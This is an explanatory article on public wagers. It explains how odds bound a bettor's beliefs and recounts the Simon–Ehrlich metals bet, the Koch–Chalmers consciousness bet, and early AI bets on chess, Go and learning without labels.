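# Public wagers about AI: terms, outcomes and disputes

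## What is a public wager, and how do its odds express a belief?

A public wager is a bet between named parties who publish its terms, partly to put a disagreement on record. Scientists have made such bets for centuries. People who disagree about artificial intelligence (AI) have made them since at least 1968, when one bet on whether a computer would beat him at chess. Others have since bet on mathematics, on economic growth and on whether humanity will survive the decade. The stakes have ranged from reputation alone to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

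### The parts of a wager

In August 2026, for example, five people negotiated a bet in public posts on X, and *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms. The claim is that US economic output per person, after inflation, will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within about a year (about 2 percent a year is normal). The deadline is the last quarter of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that this growth will happen, and the economist Benjamin Moll and one other staked $240,000 that it will not. The odds, meaning the ratio of the two stakes, are 4:1.

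The resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide who has won. In this bet, they use one official data series and measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession does not count. They include only human beings in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. The adjudicator is whoever applies the criteria. This bet relies almost entirely on the published statistics, and a neutral arbiter, whom the parties have yet to choose, steps in only if the result is ambiguous or disputed.

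The five bettors split their bet into three direct pairings, such as MacAskill's $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and adjust the sums for inflation. Nobody holds the money until the bet is settled, so each bettor also runs a counterparty risk, the chance that the loser cannot or will not pay. MacAskill's side wins as soon as one qualifying quarter appears, while Moll's side must wait until early 2034 to win, unless the other side makes a concession (admits defeat early).

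### The break-even probability

At 3:1, one side risks three units to win one, and the other risks one to win three. People write the numbers in either order, so it is safest to check how much each side stands to lose. The growth bettors' document, for example, has "4:1" in the terms and "1:4" in its list of posts.

Suppose a bettor risks an amount *a* to win an amount *b*, and thinks the chance of winning is *p*. On average the bettor expects to gain *p* × *b* and to lose (1 − *p*) × *a*. These cancel out when

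*p* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *a*, which rearranges to *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

If a bettor stakes *a* against an opponent's *b*, the break-even probability is the bettor's own stake divided by the sum of both stakes, or *a*/(*a* + *b*). A bettor expects a profit if they think their chance of winning is higher than that, and a loss if they think it is lower. Bookmakers often quote decimal odds instead, which give the total sum *D* that a winner gets back for each unit staked. Whelan, who teaches a course on betting at University College Dublin, gives the break-even rate as 1/*D*, which is equivalent because *D* is (*a* + *b*)/*a*.

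| Odds | Risks | To win | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even, either side | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 3:1, larger stake | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| 3:1, smaller stake | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 10:1, larger stake | 10 | 1 | 90.9% |
| 10:1, smaller stake | 1 | 10 | 9.1% |

The two sides' figures always add up to 100 percent, because each side can win what the other can lose. Both sides therefore share one threshold, which in the growth bet is 60,000/300,000, or 20 percent. MacAskill's side should like the bet if they put the chance of explosive growth above that threshold, and Moll's side should like it if they put the chance below.

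### Why odds only bound a belief

Readers cannot infer anyone's actual estimate from the number. MacAskill could gladly take the same bet whether he thought explosive growth had a 25 percent or a 90 percent chance.

In 2022, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* to bet against people who thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) might be close. Definitions vary, but AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The two listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that can reliably do the dishes, and bet that no more than one would be reached by a given date. For January 1, 2026, one person accepted at even odds, with $500 on each side. For January 1, 2030, Barnett and Besiroglu asked for 3:1 odds in their favor, and a second person put up $1,500 against their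 $500.

Barnett then said he thought he had a more than 50 percent chance of losing the 2030 bet. Taking the bet was still consistent with that belief. As the table shows, he was risking $500 to win $1,500, so he needed only a 25 percent chance of winning to break even, which he thought he had. His opponent needed to be more than 75 percent sure of winning.

A refusal to bet is just as easy to misread. Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a post that gave a chance of over 30 percent to dangerous capabilities within three to seven years. Commenters objected that someone could hold that view and still turn down a bet that is profitable on average only if the chance is above 75 percent. The reply was that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should give them a much higher chance than 30 percent. That is reasonable, but it also means that a refusal would have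 put an upper limit on someone's probability for the milestones and shown little about their probability for AGI.

At longer odds the two bounds become very lopsided. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out a 10:1 bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of that year. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, risks $20,000 on yes. Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known skeptic of generative AI, risks $2,000 on no. Brundage has to be at least about 91 percent sure of winning for the bet to make sense as a gamble. Marcus needs to believe only that his chance of winning is above 9 percent, so he could also be nearly certain that he will win. The two added a note advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

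Occasionally both parties publish their actual probability estimates. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (Remmelt and Abramovitch, 2025), Remmelt staked $5,000 against Abramovitch's $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026, which made the break-even probability 16.7 percent. Remmelt put his chance of winning at roughly 25 percent, and Abramovitch put it at about 4 percent. By their own estimates, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 on average and Abramovitch $3,800. Remmelt later cut his estimate to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet. The odds therefore bound what a person believed when they made the bet, which may differ from what they believe now.

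When two people give an event different probabilities, both expect to profit from a bet at odds corresponding to any probability between the two. In *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, Aldous and Bruss (2023) imagine two friends who give an event a 20 percent and a 30 percent chance and bet at odds corresponding to 25 percent. Aldous and Bruss call this a gentleman's bet, and note that a dishonest bettor might misstate his belief to get better odds.

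Measuring a person's belief exactly requires the price at which they would take either side of a bet, which the philosophers Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe as the traditional meaning of a "fair" bet. A public bettor normally commits to only one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* also mentions an old worry that even a fair price measures the chance of both the event happening and the prize being paid. The argument over whether bets reveal beliefs at all comes later.

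### What a public bet is for

One reason to publish odds, even though they reveal little about a person's exact belief, is that a bet commits the person to a claim that other people can check. Kevin Kelly co-founded Long Bets, a registry of public wagers. In a history of scientific betting printed in *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002), he wrote that public wagers "sharpen logic, filter out the halfhearted."

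The claim that two people can agree to check in a bet may not be quite the one they disagree about. Remmelt expected a crash by 2029, most plausibly among investors, while customers might still be paying for their subscriptions, so he wanted criteria based on investment. Abramovitch worried that interest rates or tariffs could trigger those, and the two compromised on the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, with a deadline in 2026. By early 2026 the AI companies' revenue had made it impossible for Remmelt to win, and Abramovitch, commenting under *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, said he had asked for payment. The result is evidence against a collapse in revenue by 2026, but much weaker evidence about whether investment will crash by 2029.

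The other reason to publish a bet's terms is that the record lets people score the bettors' judgment later. Kelly describes a book at Bell Labs in which employees wrote down their bets for several decades, until it disappeared in 1990. There was no copy, so nobody can now work out who at Bell Labs had good judgment. In the model of Aldous and Bruss, two bettors with unbiased estimates bet at the midpoint between those estimates, and they bet more the further apart the estimates are. The first bettor's average gain is proportional to the variance of the second's errors minus the variance of the first's. The more accurate bettor therefore makes money in the long run, though luck can easily outweigh the difference in any single bet.

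A count of wins is not much evidence of a bettor's skill without the odds. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2020, put his public record at 21 wins and no losses, and argued that such a streak is almost all signal. He had just won a bet at 2:1, his $100 against $50, so he needed a two-in-three chance of winning to break even. If all 21 had been separate bets on those terms, a bettor with no special insight would win every one about once in 5,000 tries. At 10:1, the same bettor would have a perfect record about once in seven tries.

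### Cash, charity and reputation

In a cash bet the loser pays the winner, while in a charity bet the winner chooses who receives the money. Long Bets allows only charity bets, and Kelly, in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* (2008), says this is to avoid laws against wagering. The Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets* also sets even odds for every bet, so a bet there shows only whether each party thinks the prediction is more or less than 50 percent likely to come true.

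The odds of a charity bet can still express a belief, even though the loser's money does some good. Marcus and Brundage pledged to donate their full stakes whoever wins, so their bet decides only who picks the recipients. This need not change the break-even point. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity is half as good as his own, he has half as much to lose and half as much to gain, so the ratio stays at ten to one. However, both men have less reason to care about the outcome.

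Some bets involve no money. Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on AI risk, disagreed about whether an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano proposed a stake in "epistemic credit." If an AI won gold, an observer who had trusted the two equally should give Yudkowsky twice the weight, because 16 is twice 8. If none did, Christiano should get about 1.1 times the weight, because he had given that outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84. On a logarithmic scale where a doubling of weight is one unit, Yudkowsky was risking an eighth of a unit to win one. The formula for cash bets puts his break-even point at one in nine, or 11 percent, between the two estimates. Christiano later added that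 neither of them had thought very carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to update much either way.

A reader of that exchange set up a prediction market on the same question. In a prediction market, many people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, so a price of 20 cents serves as a group forecast of 20 percent. Traders can usually sell before the event, and nobody has to defend a view under their own name. One trader reported pushing the price down from 58 to 40 percent, still far above what either Christiano or Yudkowsky believed. That one person could move the price so far suggests that few people were trading. Markets can also have a problem with insiders, whereas the two people in a wager at least know whom they are betting against. Drew, in *When Will We Reach AGI*, described companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential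 information.

### Faster and slower sides

People who bet on rapid AI progress may also fear its effects. Greg Colbourn, who took the pessimistic side of the wager in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, thought AGI was at most five years away and put the chance of doom if it arrives at about 90 percent. Brundage expects very fast progress and wants to slow it down. If MacAskill wins his bet, Moll will send the $40,000 to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks. Doubters' attitudes are no easier to infer from their bets. Remmelt, who bet on the crash, planned to spend any winnings on organizing communities to resist the AI companies.

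More neutral labels are the *faster side*, for the party betting that AI will reach some mark by the deadline, and the *slower side*, for the party betting that it won't. The labels don't indicate whether a bettor would be pleased to win.

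## What did the resource-scarcity wager of 1980 and other famous bets prove?

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. Simon won. A single decade of metal prices is far too small a test to prove that the world is not running out of resources, though many people have since taken the result as proof. Longer price records favor Simon on the narrower question of metals.

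Ehrlich's bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) had warned that a growing population would outgrow its supplies. Simon thought that more people meant more solutions. He argued that when a material becomes scarce and its price rises, people use less, look for new deposits, invent substitutes and recycle until the material is cheaper than before. Hannah Ritchie's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (Our World in Data, 2025) recounts that Ehrlich had once said he would take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000." Simon replied by offering to bet $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise in the long run. Ehrlich could choose the materials and any period longer than a year.

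### How the payment worked

Ehrlich accepted with two colleagues, John Holdren and John Harte. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper at the prices of September 29, 1980. Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) describes the bet as a kind of futures contract in which Simon would sell Ehrlich's group the same quantities ten years later at the 1980 price, adjusted for inflation. Simon would pay the difference if the metals were then worth more than that price, and Ehrlich's group would pay it if they were worth less.

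The 1980 bet had no fixed odds, because the loser paid in proportion to how far prices had moved against him. Ehrlich's group could lose at most the value of the basket, while Simon's possible loss was unlimited, which may be one reason he cut the stake from $10,000 to $1,000 before signing.

In September 1990 the same quantities of metal cost $1,003.93, almost exactly what they had cost in 1980. But consumer prices had risen by about 58 percent in the meantime, so the basket would have had to cost $1,580 to keep its real value. The difference was

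$1,000 × 1.58 − $1,003.93 = $576.07.

Ehrlich mailed Simon a check for $576.07 in October 1990, with a sheet of metal prices and, according to SEJ's *The Bet*, no note. That amount is about 36 percent of $1,580, which is how far the real price of the basket had fallen. Cato Unbound puts inflation at 57.4 percent, which would have made the check about $570, so the parties presumably used a slightly higher figure.

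Tin accounted for $227 of Ehrlich's check, or nearly 40 percent. Its price fell from $8.72 a pound in 1980 to $3.88 in 1990, which reduced his $200 worth of tin to $89. To break even on tin, he needed it to be worth $316.

The inflation clause decided who won. Without it, Simon would have owed Ehrlich's group $3.93. The clause was reasonable, because a general rise in prices doesn't show that metals in particular are scarce.

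### Was Simon lucky?

Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet for every ten-year window between 1900 and 2008, each time putting equal sums into the five metals and adjusting for consumer prices. Ehrlich would have won in 61 of the 99 windows. The 1980s were among the 15 worst decades he could have picked, and the best was 1998 to 2008. In *Betting the Future of the Planet*, the historian Paul Sabin (2013) suggests that the 1980s went badly for Ehrlich because 1980 came at the end of a decade of mostly rising metal prices.

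Emmett and Grabowski, in *Better lucky than good* (2022), treated the bet as a short sale, a trade that pays off if prices fall. They found that spreading the money over more materials would have saved Ehrlich a few hundred dollars, but he still would have lost, so the choice of decade hurt him more than the choice of metals. They also simulated the two men making the bet repeatedly, and the blog post *More evidence that Julian Simon was lucky in the Simon-Ehrlich bet* (2022) reports the results.

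Pooley and Tupy sided with Simon in HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight*, but they measured prices differently. They divided the price of each metal by the hourly pay of American blue-collar workers to show how long someone must work to buy it. They also repeated the analysis without the years in which the United States was at war, because the original contract canceled the bet if the country was at war near the closing date.

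| Rerun | Windows | Ehrlich wins | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues, ten years | 99 | 61.6% | 38.4% |
| Kiel and colleagues, 25 years | 84 | 59.5% | 40.5% |
| *Better lucky than good*, simulation | – | 63% | 37% |
| HumanProgress, hours of work | 110 | 45.8% | 54.2% |
| HumanProgress, hours of work, no war years | 73 | 30.1% | 69.9% |

The last two rows address a different question. Wages can rise for reasons unrelated to metals, so a metal can become scarcer and still take fewer hours of work to buy. Excluding war years also excludes the War on Terror, and so probably many of the windows that ended in the commodity boom of the 2000s, when Ehrlich would have done well.

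The first rows are weaker evidence for Ehrlich than they look, though. Neighboring windows share nine of their ten years, and only ten separate decades fit in the period, so 61 wins out of 99 is not far from what chance might produce. Ehrlich's average gain of 12.8 percent also comes partly from averaging percentage changes. If a price halves over one decade and doubles over the next, a buyer loses 50 percent and then gains 100 percent. The average gain is 25 percent, even though the price ends where it started.

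When Ritchie scored each metal in the bet separately, decade by decade, Simon and Ehrlich each won about half the time. Since 1900, real prices have moved up and down around much the same level, with chromium a possible exception, while the world's yearly output of copper has grown 40-fold and that of nickel 250-fold. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that population growth was exhausting the supply, and it fits quite well with Simon's original claim that prices would not rise in the long run. But if prices have no trend, the outcome of a ten-year bet on their direction is close to chance, and Simon was lucky to win by as much as he did.

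### Metal prices and the real dispute

Ehrlich and Simon disagreed about whether population growth makes people worse off by using up what they depend on. Their bet connected that question to metal prices through several steps: population growth would have to increase demand, demand would have to outrun supply, and the shortage would have to raise the prices of five particular metals by September 1990. Each step allowed factors unrelated to the dispute to affect the outcome of the bet.

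Tin, for example, fell in price partly for reasons Simon would have predicted. Miners found rich new deposits in the Brazilian Amazon, and packagers switched to aluminum and plastic. But an international cartel had also been holding tin off the market to keep the price up. When it ran out of money, the price fell by more than half between October 1985 and March 1986. The cartel's collapse is not evidence for or against Simon's view of population growth.

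Lawn (2010) objects in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet* that prices show how scarce one resource is relative to others, so relative prices might hardly move if everything became scarcer together. Many of the things Ehrlich worried about, such as the climate and the survival of species, have no market price, so a bet on metal prices could not measure them. After losing, he said he still expected the metals to go up eventually but called that "a minor point," as quoted in The Daily Omnivore's *Simon–Ehrlich Wager* (2013). He was most worried about the planet's declining capacity to absorb the damage people do.

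Ehrlich chose the metals himself and evidently expected them to get more expensive, so the result still counts against that belief. He seems eventually to have accepted this. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), an obituary by a friend of thirty years, reports that he admitted not knowing enough economics in 1980 to appreciate how markets can drive prices down. There is stronger evidence than the bet against his broader forecasts. As Sabin notes, the worldwide famines that Ehrlich predicted never came, and life expectancy and incomes rose as the population grew.

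A bet fits a dispute better when it is on the same quantity as the forecast. In 2005 the investment banker Matthew Simmons bet $5,000 that oil, then about $65 a barrel, would average more than $200 in 2010. It averaged $80. Simmons bet on the price he had forecast, much as Warren Buffett later bet on the returns of an index fund. But the result of one five-year bet is weak evidence about whether oil will run short over a century.

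A close fit also does not guarantee that the loser will be persuaded. Around the time of Ehrlich's check, the climate scientist James Hansen won $100 from the skeptic Ellsaesser, after 1990 was the warmest year on record by three measures. Ellsaesser told Donella Meadows that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion had not changed.

### The rematch that never happened

According to Reason's *Losing Proposition*, Simon wanted to bet again, for $20,000. In May 1995 he challenged environmentalists in the *San Francisco Chronicle* to bet on "any trend pertaining to material human welfare," as The Scientist's *Notebook* records. Three days later, Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered to bet $1,000 on each of 15 trends they expected to get worse between 1994 and 2004. Their list included global temperature, carbon dioxide in the air, deaths from AIDS, the ocean fish catch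 per person, firewood per person in developing countries, and the gap between the richest and poorest tenths of humanity.

Simon refused all 15. He said the offer was like predicting better athletic performances at the Olympics and having opponents who would bet only on the weather or the condition of the track. He wanted to bet on direct measures of welfare, such as life expectancy and food supply.

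Desrochers, Geloso and Szurmak later worked out who would have won the bets, and the economist Bryan Caplan discusses their results in *Truth Serum*. By 2004 Ehrlich and Schneider would have won eleven and Simon one, with three too uncertain to call. Simon would have lost a net of about $10,000 on the twelve clear bets. With more recent data, Ehrlich and Schneider would have won nine and Simon three, partly because AIDS deaths rose and then fell sharply. On the measures Simon preferred, he would have won almost everything, with skin cancer the exception. Life expectancy at birth, for instance, rose from 66.1 years in 1994 to 68.7 in 2004.

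The two lists conflict little. For example, Ehrlich and Schneider wanted to bet on the ocean catch, while Simon wanted to bet on how much fish people eat, including farmed fish. The ocean catch can fall while fish consumption rises, so both sides could forecast correctly and still disagree about whether things were getting worse. By 1995, much of the dispute was about which facts mattered, which a bet could not settle.

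Caplan draws a more favorable lesson. He thinks a bet has force because both sides accept the measure beforehand, so the loser cannot disown it afterward. He also notes that the 15 predictions were mild by Ehrlich's standards, and concludes that even the prospect of betting makes people more careful. The wording of the predictions supports him on that. But both sides can agree on a poor measure, so anyone else who wants to know about scarcity still has to ask what metal prices can show about it.

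### A case of wine on consciousness

The neuroscientist Christof Koch and the philosopher David Chalmers made a bet that suited their dispute better than Simon and Ehrlich's did, but its terms were less precise. In June 1998, in a bar in Bremen, Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a specific signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Such optimism was common at the time. Two years earlier, Koch's collaborator Francis Crick had declared that scientists would find the neural correlates of consciousness by the end of the century, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023).

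Nobody wrote the terms down, and within two decades both men had forgotten them. The terms survived because the journalist Per Snaprud, who told the story in New Scientist (2018), had interviewed Chalmers the day after the bet and kept the cassette. On the tape, Chalmers describes the target as "a small set of neurons characterised by a small list of intrinsic properties," probably fewer than ten, and says it will be clear in 25 years.

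Koch and Chalmers immediately began arguing over the recovered wording. Koch had come to favor integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to how a system's parts interact, and he proposed a "hot zone" at the back of the brain's cortex as his candidate. Chalmers objected that the theory's central quantity is a property of a network, so it could not count as an intrinsic property of particular neurons. Koch answered that intrinsic factors such as genes shape how neurons connect, which makes intrinsic and network properties hard to separate. They also discussed how large a "small set" of neurons could be.

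The bet's vague terms didn't matter in the end. On June 23, 2023, at a conference in New York, researchers presented tests of integrated information theory and its main rival, and the results favored neither outright. John Horgan reports in Scientific American's *A 25-Year-Old Bet about Consciousness Has Finally Been Settled* that Chalmers said it was clear that things were not clear, and that Koch agreed, went off stage and came back with the wine. The two friends settled easily because the evidence was far from meeting the bet's terms. If a single theory had been winning, they could have argued at length over what counted as "clear" and "small". Vague terms like these also favor the skeptic, since a serious argument about whether something is clear suggests that it isn't.

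Koch's loss is good evidence that he was too optimistic in 1998, but not for Chalmers's best-known view, that a physical account of the brain may never explain why experience feels like anything. The bet was about finding a correlate, which Chalmers told Snaprud is different from an explanation, so that question could have stayed open even if Koch had won. The two have renewed the bet for 25 years, to 2048. Chalmers said he hoped to lose but suspected he would win.

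### How people remember the bets

Retellings tend to make the results sound more decisive than they were. Reason reported that Ehrlich's group had sent Simon $1,000. Kiel and colleagues and Marketplace (2025) both write that the prices of all five metals fell even before adjusting for inflation, but then the $1,000 basket could not have ended the decade at $1,003.93. Our World in Data says the basket dropped by $576, which would be a fall of 58 percent instead of 36. A news report quoted in Leiter Reports' *Chalmers/Koch bet regarding consciousness* (2023) says Koch had bet on discovering the mechanism by which neurons produce consciousness, a much bolder claim than the one on the cassette.

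Most environmental economics textbooks mention the Simon–Ehrlich bet, according to Kiel and colleagues, and Sabin describes conservative commentators citing it as evidence that environmentalists are fearmongers, including on climate change. Yet Simon turned down Ehrlich's 1995 offer to bet on a set of trends that included rising temperature and carbon dioxide. Legal Planet observed that when Ehrlich died in March 2026, virtually every obituary discussed the metals bet and nearly all left out its background.

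## How did bets on chess, Go and neural networks turn out?

People who bet on the machines lost most of the early wagers about AI, and the machines usually reached the required level a few years after the deadline. These bets were easier to settle than a bet on metal prices, because a person and a program can play each other, but the results were sometimes just as hard to interpret.

### David Levy's bet

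The oldest well-known bet about AI began at a party in Edinburgh in 1968. Donald Michie, who ran the university's department of machine intelligence, had invited David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, to a workshop. As Levy tells it in the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), the AI researcher John McCarthy lost a game of chess to him there and then said that a program would beat him within ten years. Levy, who had easily beaten a program at a conference a few weeks earlier, thought this was nonsense. He offered to bet £500, when he was earning £895 a year. McCarthy called across the room to Michie, who asked for half of the bet.

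They shook hands on a deadline of the end of August 1978 and wrote nothing down. Over the next few years the bet grew. Seymour Papert, another AI researcher, offered to bet on five years, but Levy told him that would be unfair and accepted a £250 bet on the original ten years instead. Ed Kozdrowicki, one of the programmers of the chess program COKO, joined for another £250 in about 1971. Around 1974 Michie doubled his share to £500 and made a side bet that any program that beat Levy would be one Michie had helped to develop. The doubled share brought the total to £1,250.

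Levy played some shorter matches before the deadline. He remembers a two-game match against a program from Northwestern University and another against MIT's MacHack. Each ended after Levy won the first game, because the program could no longer win the match. He also helped run the annual tournaments where programmers met and swapped ideas, which he considered the main reason the programs kept improving.

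### Toronto, 1978

The deciding match began on August 26, 1978, five days before the deadline, in a soundproof booth at the Canadian National Exhibition in Toronto. Levy played David Slate and Larry Atkin's Chess 4.7, the reigning computer champion. The program ran on a powerful computer in Minnesota and sent its moves over an open telephone line. The match was to last up to six games, and Levy needed only a tie to win the bet.

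Levy nearly lost the first game. He underestimated a piece sacrifice and ended up three pawns down, but the program failed to win the ending and the game was a draw. He won the next two by "doing nothing" very carefully. Programs of that time calculated short sequences of moves well but had no long-term plan, so Levy checked the next few moves for tactical tricks and otherwise made quiet moves whose purpose lay too far ahead for the program to calculate.

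That left him needing half a point from three games, so in the fourth he tried a sharp, unsound opening to see whether he could out-calculate the program. He lost that game, then returned to his do-nothing strategy in the fifth and won. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* gives the moves of all five games and the final score, 3½–1½.

The match was less close than the first game suggests, and Levy was still a heavy favorite in the last week of the ten-year bet. He later estimated that the program was at least 200 rating points weaker than he was. Under the standard chess rating formula, a player with a 200-point advantage scores about 76 percent. If every game had produced a winner, a program 200 points weaker would have had about a 3 percent chance of winning at least four of the six games. The match score implies a gap of about 150 points, which would raise that chance to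 about 7 percent.

In a Spectator column that November, Levy (1978) wrote that the match had been far harder than he had thought possible when he made the bet. He also thought a computer might well be world champion "within a decade or two."

McCarthy sent his check with a friendly letter. He wrote that he didn't mind losing, because he had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, and all the real progress had come from brute force, which means searching huge numbers of positions without much understanding. But the bet set no conditions on how the program should work, so McCarthy would still have collected his money if Chess 4.7 had won the match by a method he didn't consider intelligent.

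Michie and Papert also paid. According to Levy, Kozdrowicki never did, so Levy collected £1,000 of his £1,250.

### The prize and the defeat

In 1979 the computer scientist Dan McCracken bet Levy $1,000 that a program would beat him within another five years. Levy won that bet too. In 1984 he beat the new computer champion, Cray Blitz, 4–0, though one of the games may have been a forfeit after a hardware failure.

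By then Levy could see serious progress coming, and he made no more bets. Instead he offered $1,000 to the programmers of the first program to beat him in a match, and persuaded the magazine *Omni* to add $4,000. Unlike a bet, the prize didn't require him to think he would probably win, so he could keep challenging programmers without claiming that he was still the stronger player.

The program Deep Thought won the prize in London at the end of 1989. Levy had predicted that he would lose 4–0, and he did. He said afterward that the program was stronger than he had been at his best. *ComputerChess History* calls the defeat more decisive than most people had imagined.

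McCarthy's forecast, which took 21 years to come true instead of ten, was cautious by the standards of his field. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion by 1968, provided the rules let it compete. According to AGIRecord, a website that collects predictions about AI, the best programs in 1968 still played well below master level. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 39 years after the prediction. McCarthy made his bet in 1968 and chose a much easier target, beating a strong national player.

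Levy's "decade or two" was a better forecast than either, since Deep Blue's victory came 19 years after he wrote it. He also recalls an article from around 1986 in which he plotted the performance of programs against humans by year and drew a straight line through the points. The line implied that a program would beat the world champion in a match in 1997. But in 1997 he doubted that IBM could have improved Deep Blue enough in the 15 months since it lost its first match with Kasparov. He explained that he had spent many years hearing people predict faster progress than occurred.

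### Tromp and Cook's bet on Go

Go was much harder for computers than chess. Amateur Go players progress through kyu grades, which count down to 1-kyu, and then dan grades, which count up from 1-dan, or *shodan*. In 1997 the software developer Darren Cook asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1-dan. John Tromp, a Dutch 1-kyu player, wondered whether people would be so optimistic with $1,000 at stake. He offered to bet that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, and Cook accepted.

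Thirteen years later they had to work out what the bet meant in practice. According to Computer-go.info, which published the arrangements, the original terms let Cook use any hardware he could bring to the playing site. Cook took this to mean roughly what a serious enthusiast might have at home. The two discussed a limit of $5,000, then agreed that he could connect to a remote computer for every round after the first two. They cut the match from ten games to seven. They also gave each player more time because someone had to relay the moves between a real board and the computer, and at five seconds a move that alone could use up 20 minutes of a long game.

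Zen's author kept it out of the match, although it was the strongest program. Cook ran Many Faces of Go on his laptop instead, and Tromp beat it 4–0 in London at the end of December 2010. The British Go Association's *London Open 2010* reports that Tromp thought the games had been closer than the score. He would not repeat the bet, because he expected to lose in a couple of years if the programs kept improving at the same rate.

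In January 2012 John Tromp played a best-of-five match online against the Go program Zen. *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012), in the American Go E-Journal, announced the match as a rerun of his bet. Players followed it in a forum thread, *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012), as Zen took a 2–1 lead and then won 3–1. Two months later Zen beat the professional Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap, meaning it started with four extra pieces on the board. In March 2016, little more than five years after Tromp won his bet, Google's AlphaGo beat a top-ranked human, as *Google's Go Computer Beats Top-Ranked Human* (Morris, 2016) reported.

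The optimists in Cook's survey, who were estimating when a program would reach 1-dan, may have been right. Zen reached 3-dan on a Go server in 2009, on a scale only slightly more generous than the European one. That rating may have been too high, because people online rarely played Zen more than twice and so had little chance to learn its weaknesses. Even so, a 1-dan program probably existed before the deadline. Cook lost anyway because he needed an available program that could beat Tromp, who had improved from 1-kyu to 2-dan by 2010.

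Go programs improved in a way nobody could have foreseen in 1997. For years, faster processors barely helped them, because their algorithms made poor use of the extra speed. In 2006 researchers published a method that judges a move by playing out many partly random games from it. With this method, faster hardware let programs play more trial games and so choose better moves. Most of the progress between 1997 and 2010 probably came in the last few years of that period, and programs kept improving after the bet ended.

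### A gelato for learning without labels

Researchers have also bet on which methods will work. In 1995 Larry Jackel and Vladimir Vapnik bet each other dinners on the future of neural networks. Jackel's department at AT&T worked on both neural-network chips and a rival technique, the support vector machine, according to the home page of LeCun, who worked there.

Alexei Efros and Jitendra Malik, two computer-vision researchers at Berkeley, bet on a narrower question in 2014. Malik had helped develop R-CNN, a system that finds objects in photographs. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) reported that R-CNN scored 53.3 percent on Pascal VOC, a standard test, improving on the previous best result by more than 30 percent. The team first trained a neural network on ImageNet, a large collection of hand-labeled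 photographs, and then adjusted it for detection.

Efros was surprised that this first stage, known as pre-training, helped so much, because the ImageNet labels were very different from the Pascal ones. He wondered whether the labels mattered at all or whether the network simply benefited from seeing more pictures. *"The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!" (almost) 10 Years Later* (Efros, 2023) gives the text of the bet, dated September 23, 2014. If some method matched or beat R-CNN on Pascal detection within a year, without any extra human labels, Malik would buy Efros a gelato with one scoop of chocolate and one of vanilla.

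Efros lost the bet. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015), Doersch, Gupta and Efros trained a network on unlabeled photographs to predict the relative position of two patches from the same picture. It scored about six percentage points higher than a network trained on the Pascal pictures alone, but about eight points lower than R-CNN with ImageNet labels. This was the best result they knew of without outside labels.

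The gap closed over the next four years. Goyal (2019) mentioned the gelato bet in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* and wrote that the hope behind it was still unfulfilled. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reported 76.6 percent on Pascal after pre-training without labels, against 74.7 percent with them, though it used the best network for each method, so the networks differed. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) made a stricter comparison, with the same detector and training setup for both, and also found that pre-training without labels could beat pre-training with them.

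These later papers beat a much harder standard than R-CNN's original score, because detectors in general had improved. The bet didn't specify whether a winning method could use a better detector, so Efros might have had a case for claiming his gelato before 2019, though he had none in September 2015.

The bet may have helped bring about the result it was about. Efros presents it as the start of his work on learning without labels, and says the first four papers in this line of work appeared at one conference in 2015.

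### How late were the losers?

| Forecast | Made | Years allowed | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell: a computer is chess champion | 1958 | 10 | 39 |
| McCarthy: a program beats Levy | 1968 | 10 | 21 |
| McCracken: a program beats Levy | 1979 | 5 | about 10 |
| Cook: a program beats Tromp | 1997 | about 13 | about 14 |
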